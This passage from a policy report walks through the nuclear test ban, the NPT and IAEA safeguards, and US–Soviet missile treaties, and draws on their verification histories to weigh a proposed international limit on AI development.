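The technical reason for leaving out underground tests soon disappeared. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor them as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They could have done about ten times better with the network the Geneva scientists recommended, which nobody built. But by then the laboratories had large underground programmes to defend. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Governments signed a complete ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

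### Who paid for the pause

Kennedy concluded that an open society had suffered for trusting a closed one. In his March 1962 address he argued that a free country cannot keep its best scientists waiting for a test that may never happen, while a closed one can prepare in secret. Bundy had argued the previous November that the United States would find it hard to prepare for something it had promised by treaty not to do. The Soviet Union gained from resuming tests first, because it collected months of data before the Americans could test in the atmosphere. Seaborg thought the Soviets had caught up with or passed the Americans in parts of hydrogen bomb design.

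The pause harmed the United States less than this account suggests. Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had not produced nuclear superiority. In mid-1962 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that the United States was still ahead in smaller, high-yield weapons and would probably benefit from a complete ban. American trust was also limited. During the pause, scientists at Los Alamos ran secret experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which the government did not count as tests. In early August 1961, before the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, Kennedy told his advisers that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". The Soviet Union resumed first, so he avoided the blame for ending the pause.

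His claim about standby laboratories also looks weaker in hindsight. From 1963 to 1993 the United States kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. Underground tests kept the scientists busy, so readiness would have been harder to maintain under a complete ban. Still, readiness depended partly on funding, and the government had spent too little on it during the moratorium.

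The partial test ban treaty owed more to the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China than to the moratorium, though some credit the moratorium with producing it. The pause gave negotiators almost three years to draft terms, and the dispute over detection led both governments to fund research in seismology. But the partial ban had been proposed within six months of the start of the pause, and Khrushchev accepted it only after both sides had finished large new series of tests. The pause may even have delayed a complete ban, because seismologists needed underground explosions to learn how to recognise them. The best argument for the moratorium is that it kept three nuclear powers from testing for 34 months and did them little lasting harm.

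### Banning what can be detected

The treaty banned the tests that each side could identify from outside the other's territory. Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that it "banned only what could be seen", though seismographs could already detect many of the underground tests it allowed.

Applied to another technology, the same rule would forbid any activity that a rival could detect and identify from a distance, but permit anything that a country could hide or pass off as harmless. If engineers could test a new weapon either on an open range or inside an ordinary factory, the rule would ban only the tests on the range, even if the engineers could learn just as much in the factory. For AI, it might limit the largest data centres but allow any training run that looked from outside like everyday use.

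Such a ban restrains anyone only to the extent that the hidden route is slower, more expensive or less useful. Governments can easily misjudge this, as Seaborg did, because nobody has yet had much reason to improve that route. The ban should also cover more as detection instruments improve. The 1963 treaty set no date for reviewing its exception for underground tests, so the exception outlasted the technical problem that had justified it.

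## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments began signing in July 1968, mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the partial test ban restricted countries that tested them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but in 2026 nine countries have it.

### The bargain

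The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else to get them. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

The other members get two things in return. The first is a right to civil nuclear energy, with a promise that countries with the technology will help share it. The second is a promise to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

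The treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

A country without the bomb may also benefit from the treaty because the treaty binds its neighbours. If two rivals each want a bomb mainly because the other might build one, they are in a stag hunt, and inspections can give each side the confidence it needs to hold back.

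### What Washington and Moscow wanted

The United States and the Soviet Union designed the treaty together, and West Germany was the country that most concerned them. In the early 1960s Washington proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, with West Germans among the crews, partly so that West Germany would not want a bomb of its own. Moscow rejected any treaty that allowed such a fleet. After Washington dropped the idea, the talks moved quickly, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. At the time, American troops were fighting North Vietnamese forces that the Soviet Union was arming.

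Each superpower therefore asked its own allies to forgo nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had already ended its nuclear help to China, and it required its Eastern European allies to return used reactor fuel. West Germany, Italy and Japan were among the countries most able to build a bomb, and all three relied on American protection. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan did not until 1976. The coalition Amodei proposes, by contrast, would ask for restraint mainly from its adversaries.

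The allies also feared that foreign inspectors would steal their companies' secrets, while companies in the nuclear-weapon states would escape inspection. To reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to inspectors as well. In negotiations over the detailed rules in 1970 and 1971, West Germany and Japan pressed for limits on access. Routine inspections would cover only agreed points in plants that the country had declared, a limit that Iraq later exploited.

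### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. They have four main parts:

1. **Declarations.** A country reports what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the design of each plant. For a new plant, it must do this as soon as it decides to build.
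2. **Material accounting.** For each part of a plant, the operator adds the material that arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what is there.
3. **Seals and cameras.** A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record what happens between visits.
4. **Inspections.** Inspectors check the records, count and measure the material, and take samples. They also look for tricks such as dummy fuel, or material that the operator has borrowed from another plant for the day.

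Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should have 520 kg. If it has 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, which could mean theft or only imprecise measurement.

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its glossary of safeguards terms sets the quantity at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235.

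The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these estimates with the agency's goals for how quickly it should notice a loss.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
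| The same materials in pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Less enriched uranium, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

### A diversion against the clock

A country might store plutonium oxide, a pure compound, under safeguards, with inspectors visiting every 30 days. If officials removed 8 kg just after a visit, put dummy cans in its place and tampered with the cameras, their chemists would need 7 to 21 days to make the bomb parts. By the time the inspectors returned on day 30 and found the dummies, the parts would have been ready for 9 to 23 days.

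Surprise visits would improve the odds without any more work for the inspectors. If they have a 1 in 30 chance of coming on any given day, the chance that they come within *n* days is

1 − (29/30)^*n*

That is 21 per cent for 7 days and 51 per cent for 21 days, compared with zero on the fixed schedule. A camera that sends its pictures directly to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna could alert the agency even sooner.

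Even then, other countries would have little time to respond. Cochran argues that the agency's staff could hardly finish a report to its governing board before the bomb parts were ready, let alone give diplomats time to apply pressure. He also thinks the significant quantities are about eight times too high. The detection goals make more sense as a deterrent, since a country that expects to be caught within a month must be willing to face the consequences with perhaps one untested bomb.

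Slow theft from a large plant is harder to detect. Cochran estimates that plants that extract plutonium from used fuel usually have an accounting error of 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material they handle. A plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, of which 1 per cent is plutonium, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Between 40 and 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities, could therefore go missing each year within the margin of error.

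### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel at its declared reactors near Baghdad and found none missing. But after Israel bombed one of the reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors with much wider powers discovered its scale only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The American consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss a factory that used a new method, but one of Iraq's methods was an old one that the United States had given up soon after the Second World War.

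Iraq had also planned a diversion much like the imaginary one above. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build a single bomb within months, but the Gulf War stopped the programme.

The accounts of Iraq's declared material had been correct, but Iraq had not declared everything. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and related research. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

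Swabs have made it much harder to produce weapons-grade uranium secretly inside a declared enrichment plant, but not in a separate, hidden one. A specialist whom Cochran quotes estimated that a plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year might need less than 100 kilowatts of power and 500 square metres of floor, about the area of two tennis courts.

Countries can refuse the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. Where the protocol and full safeguards both apply, the agency can try to establish that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63 others, according to the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Where either is missing, the agency can at most verify what a country has declared. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks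 at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and had therefore probably separated more than it declared. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea responded by giving notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect.

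In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it would leave the treaty the following day, saying it had served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

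According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country except North Korea has left the treaty, and none has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true but somewhat generous, because North Korea may have separated enough plutonium for a bomb or two while it was still a member. Inspectors caught its false declaration within months. Other governments then had more than a decade to act before its first nuclear test, but an attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and China was reluctant to support harsh sanctions.

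### Iran from 2015 to 2026

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran signed the Additional Protocol the following year and applied it voluntarily until the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 2006, after which it faced years of sanctions.

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and to run only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. American officials estimated that the agreement would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. The Security Council's text, reprinted by the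 James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), ended seven earlier resolutions once the agency had reported on Iran's first steps.

The limit of 3.67 per cent matters because most of the work of enrichment comes early. About seven of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If none of those seven are lost, reaching 3.67 per cent means removing about 809 of the other atoms. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 988 in total, and reaching the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer means removing about 992.

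President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The agency estimates that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to that level, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

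On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Until the bombing, the agency carried out inspections in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. A second war, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026, damaged more sites.

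On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The board had put off this step three times in the 15 months since its finding, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

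Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the power plant at Bushehr in September but no other site. On 13 November the agency wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site, but it can't check this.

Iran argues that it does not have to accept full inspections while the United States is threatening to attack it, and points out that both rounds of strikes came after findings by the agency. In November the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington. Iran's argument does not excuse its earlier silence about the uranium traces, but it clearly illustrates the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman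 describe, because an inspector's report on a plant is also useful to an air force planning to attack it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended the inspections that had tracked its uranium.

### Supplier controls and pressure on allies

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. The Soviet Union took part, and so did France, which had not joined the treaty. The countries became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their rules in 1978. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended the rules to equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses. Export controls on AI chips now cover this kind of dual-use equipment too. The group's members also agreed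 to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material.

The controls slowed some buyers but did not stop the most determined ones. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008, the United States persuaded the suppliers to make an exception to their rule and allow civil nuclear sales to India.

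The United States had more success with countries that depended on it. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops, and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would put the whole relationship at risk, including loans for power reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

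Taiwan had a reactor of the same Canadian type as India's and was trying to learn how to separate plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 American pressure forced Taiwan to stop, but some of the work resumed in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

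The effect of such pressure is hard to measure because a leader who expects sanctions may never start a programme. H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly review forum, credits the political scientist Nicholas Miller with allowing for this. Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States, so the countries that go ahead tend to be those with little to lose, such as North Korea. South Korea and Taiwan, both autocracies in the 1970s, held back because they needed American protection. China does not need that protection, so these cases are better evidence of how the United States might hold its allies to a limit on AI than of how it might hold China to one.

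### Whether the treaty made a difference

Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant effect. The main difficulty in judging the treaty's effect is the selection effect described above. Sweden, for instance, was already giving up its interest in a bomb when it signed in 1968, so the treaty explains little of its restraint.

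In the 2016 study mentioned earlier, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year. They then paired members with non-members that had a similar estimated chance of having joined, such as 60 per cent each, and ran a regression on the matched cases.

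The estimates of 1.14 per cent a year for treaty members and 6.65 per cent for non-members mean that, among 100 otherwise similar countries, about one would be seeking nuclear weapons in a given year if all were members, and six or seven if none were. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that any factor the study missed would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the finding.

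Like hidden intentions, American pressure could explain both why a country joined the treaty and why it held back from seeking weapons. It led South Korea to ratify the treaty and cancel the French plant within a year. The treaty probably did reduce the number of countries seeking nuclear weapons, but the study can't fully separate its effect from that of the alliances and threats that supported it. The treaty also helped the United States apply pressure, because American officials found it easier to object to a programme that broke a promise.

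### The charge of unfairness

Many governments without nuclear weapons think the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain. India's Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The five states accept inspections only voluntarily, at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The other members of the NPT gave up the option of threatening to let it lapse when they agreed to make it permanent in 1995. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

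The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can reply that the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, far more than today, and that they promised to negotiate, not to disarm by a certain date. Supporters of the treaty add that its other members protect one another by forgoing nuclear weapons, whatever the five do. Argentina and Brazil, which both once had weapons programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants.

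Scheinman (2021) describes a disagreement about why disarmament is slow. Some governments see bad faith, while others blame poor relations between the great powers. The second explanation was more convincing when arsenals were shrinking quickly than it is now, when some nuclear powers are adding to theirs. Governments also disagree about whether further cuts would persuade anyone else to hold back.

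Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. The latest conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, ended after four weeks without one. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had been cut from the draft. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the members.

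By then the negotiators had also removed the draft's expressions of concern about North Korea and its direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports. Members last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

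Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the treaty's review conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, because a single dispute caused the deadlock each time in 2015, 2022 and 2026. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous". But the treaty's obligations do not depend on the conferences reaching agreement, and it had already survived failed conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005.

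## American and Soviet limits on missiles and warheads

Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI is modeled on agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own nuclear missiles. Unlike the NPT, these agreements restrained the two strongest nuclear powers, a democracy and an autocracy that could each destroy the other. At least one such agreement was in force at all times between October 1972 and February 2026.

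| Agreement | In force | Main limits | How the sides checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | 1972–1977 | No new silos for intercontinental missiles; 710 American and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 200 missile interceptors each, later 100 | Remote monitoring |
| SALT II | Never (signed 1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Remote monitoring, with rules for counting warheads |
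| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Remote monitoring, with inspections until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Remote monitoring, inspections and exchanges of data |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads each | The same, with up to 18 inspections a year |

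### Counting launchers

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, ending the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One limited defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles ready to fire. Neither side could start building silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July. Both could add some launchers on submarines if they scrapped the same number of older launchers, according to the text reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972).

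The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 silos and the United States with 1,054. Nixon could accept this because the agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had more, and because American missiles and bombers carried about twice as many warheads as Soviet ones. The agreement also allowed the United States to keep fitting its missiles with several warheads each, aimed at different targets.

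Negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because each side could count them without entering the other's territory. Neither would accept inspectors, so they relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. A satellite can photograph a silo during the months of digging, and a missile submarine takes years to build in a known shipyard. Radar can track a test flight and show how many warheads separate from the missile. Lowenthal (1982) explained to the US Congress in *The START Proposal* that once a missile is in its silo, the only sure way to count its warheads is physical inspection. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles and said that each carried three warheads, but it had tested the missile with up to seven. Together they could therefore have carried 1,650 warheads or 3,850, and Soviet satellite photographs could not have shown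 which.

Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. This was a large change for Moscow, which had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual flights partly because the photographs would help American bombers find their targets.

A joint commission dealt with suspicious activity. In one case, American officials asked about new Soviet silos of an unusual design. In 1978, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* listed them among alleged breaches. The Soviet Union said the silos were underground launch-control posts, and the US government eventually accepted this.

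The limits on launchers shifted the competition to things they didn't cover, such as missile size and the number of warheads. The Soviet Union refused to define a "heavy" missile and replaced many of its light missiles with larger ones. By 1982, its land-based missiles could lift about 4,500 tonnes of warheads and other payload, against about 1,000 tonnes for the American ones. Both sides also added thousands of warheads without building any more silos.

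The next treaty, SALT II, dealt with part of this problem through counting rules. If a side had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. The US Congress had asked for equal limits after seeing the unequal figures of 1972. In 1974 the two sides agreed on totals of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments observed its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

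### Why defences were a danger

A country that can shoot down missiles seems safer, but its rival may respond by building more of them. Suppose a country expects a surprise attack to destroy 90 per cent of its missiles, each with one warhead, and thinks it can deter the attack if 100 warheads would still get through. It needs 1,000 missiles. If its rival builds *I* interceptors that each stop 0.8 warheads on average, the number that get through from *N* missiles is

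0.1*N* − 0.8*I*

Once its rival has 100 interceptors, the country needs 1,800 missiles. In this invented case, each interceptor gives it a reason to build eight more. The rival can't be sure that the new missiles are only for retaliation, and may build more of its own.

Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. They would work best against the few missiles that survived a first strike, so each side would have more reason to strike first.

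The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defences. Each country could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States completed a site in North Dakota and closed it within months.

The treaty restricted radars as well as interceptors. A country might store interceptors in secret, but the large radars that guide them would take years to build, and satellites would see the construction. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. The Department of State (1972) explained that this would limit their use in defending targets in the interior.

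### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington.

In some ways a total ban was easier to check than a limit would have been. Under an earlier plan, each side would have kept 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles outside Europe. Each would have continued making, testing and repairing these missiles, and inspectors would have had to tell the permitted ones from the extra ones at every step. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), who worked in the Soviet foreign ministry, describe in *Verification* how a complete ban removed most of this problem. They also explain why Moscow rejected an American proposal to convert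 some missiles instead of destroying them. Removing a stage from a Pershing II would have shortened its range, but Soviet experts thought the Americans could put the stage back within 48 hours.

Inspectors first checked each side's declared stocks, at 117 Soviet and allied sites and 32 American and allied ones. They watched the destruction of missiles and could return to listed bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. They could visit only the sites on the list. The treaty also let each country keep the nuclear explosives from its warheads, because opening them for inspection would have revealed their design.

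The strictest checks took place at one factory in each country. Up to 30 inspectors could watch the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and another at Magna, in Utah, day and night, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked similar when inside its launch canister. American inspectors could have a canister opened eight times a year. At missile bases, they could also measure neutrons from a canister, since the SS-20's three warheads gave a different reading from the SS-25's one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites this as a way to identify a weapon without disrupting a base's work.

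Even this system led to disputes. In March 1990, the two sides quarrelled over CargoScan, an American machine that took X-ray images of railway wagons leaving Votkinsk. According to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, they settled the matter within weeks by changing how the Americans used the machine.

American officials became less keen on inspection once Moscow accepted it. In March 1987 they proposed inspections at any time and place, and were surprised when the Soviets agreed. That August, Time reported that the Reagan administration was easing its demands, although Reagan had long attacked earlier treaties as too hard to verify. The same terms would have given Soviet inspectors access to American weapons plants and intelligence sites, so even an open society faced a trade-off between transparency and security.

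### What changed in Moscow

Kokeyev and Androsov argue that the Soviet refusal of inspectors made sense while the United States had many more weapons, because inspectors could have shown the Americans where to aim them. They consider the refusal "an anachronism" once the two arsenals were roughly equal, around 1970. It lasted another 15 years and made other governments doubt that Soviet disarmament proposals were sincere.

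The change came after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, with on-site inspection to verify this. Many American officials thought the proposal was propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). In September Gorbachev sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, to a conference in Stockholm to accept aerial inspection of military exercises (Los Angeles Times, 1986). This was a modest test of the new policy, because the inspectors would see troops on manoeuvre but no nuclear weapons.

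Gorbachev had several reasons for wanting limits on nuclear weapons. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes a moral revulsion at these weapons so strong that Gorbachev did not want to learn more about them than he had to. The arms race was also a heavy burden on the weak Soviet economy, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had shown Soviet leaders the harm that radiation and secrecy could do.

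Political timing also influenced Soviet policy. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences. Yakovlev argued that Reagan was weak after a scandal over arms sales to Iran and would soon leave office, and that Moscow needed a dramatic offer before it lost goodwill in Europe by resuming nuclear tests. He hardly mentioned Soviet security. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed the next day.

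The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it let American inspectors into Votkinsk, and it held its first partly competitive national elections only in 1989. An autocracy could therefore accept intrusive inspection, at least under a leader who thought secrecy was harming his country, though a later leader could decide otherwise.

### Counting warheads

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited warheads as well as missiles and bombers. The sides told each other where their weapons were, allowed inspections and shared the radio data from missile tests. The Soviet Union had sometimes encoded this data, which made it harder to tell how much a missile could carry.

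Better checks were necessary partly because the arsenals were shrinking. Lowenthal had warned that deep cuts make cheating more rewarding. If one side hides 300 warheads, they equal 3 per cent of a rival's arsenal of 10,000, but 19 per cent of an arsenal of 1,550, the limit in the 2010 New START treaty.

New START replaced most of the old assumptions about how many warheads a missile carried with actual counts. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the crew opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks in a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9^10), and twenty checks over two years would have had an 88 per cent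 chance.

The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). The two sides had carried out 328 by March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them. Bombers remained a weakness in the warhead limit because each counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

### Breaches and withdrawals

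In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood about 800 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory, so it met neither condition. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was a violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. National technical means had detected the violation, but the Soviet Union took six years to admit it, and did so under a new leadership.

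The Soviet Union also objected when the United States replaced old early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain with powerful modern ones, because the treaty banned new early-warning radars outside a country's territory. The United States argued that the treaty exempted the existing radars and that it was only modernising them.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea. He did so without a Senate vote, although Nixon had needed the Senate's consent to join. Russia called the decision a mistake but said it did not feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on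 land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. Russia had other reasons to modernise, but the negotiators in 1972 had feared that missile defences would provoke this kind of reaction.

The INF Treaty ended after a long dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. American officials later said that Russia had first tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and had then tested it over a shorter distance from a truck. Together, they said, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia said the range was only 480 km, just under the limit, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that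 could fire banned cruise missiles.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, as the treaty had always provided. Continuing them might not have helped detect the 9M729, because the permanent American inspectors had been stationed at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant and a different company developed the missile. The United States announced in February 2019 that it would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a cruise missile with a range of over 500 km from a launcher similar to the ones in Romania, which made Russia's complaint about those launchers seem more plausible.

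New START failed more gradually. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data. Without inspections, American officials could not confirm the number of Russian warheads, though they thought it had stayed close to the limit.

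The Soviet and Russian breaches were mostly secret, while the American withdrawals were public and lawful. This fits the idea that open countries find it harder to cheat. But the United States left two of these treaties when it decided they no longer served its interests, and once the notice period ends, a lawful withdrawal removes a limit as completely as a breach does.

### After New START

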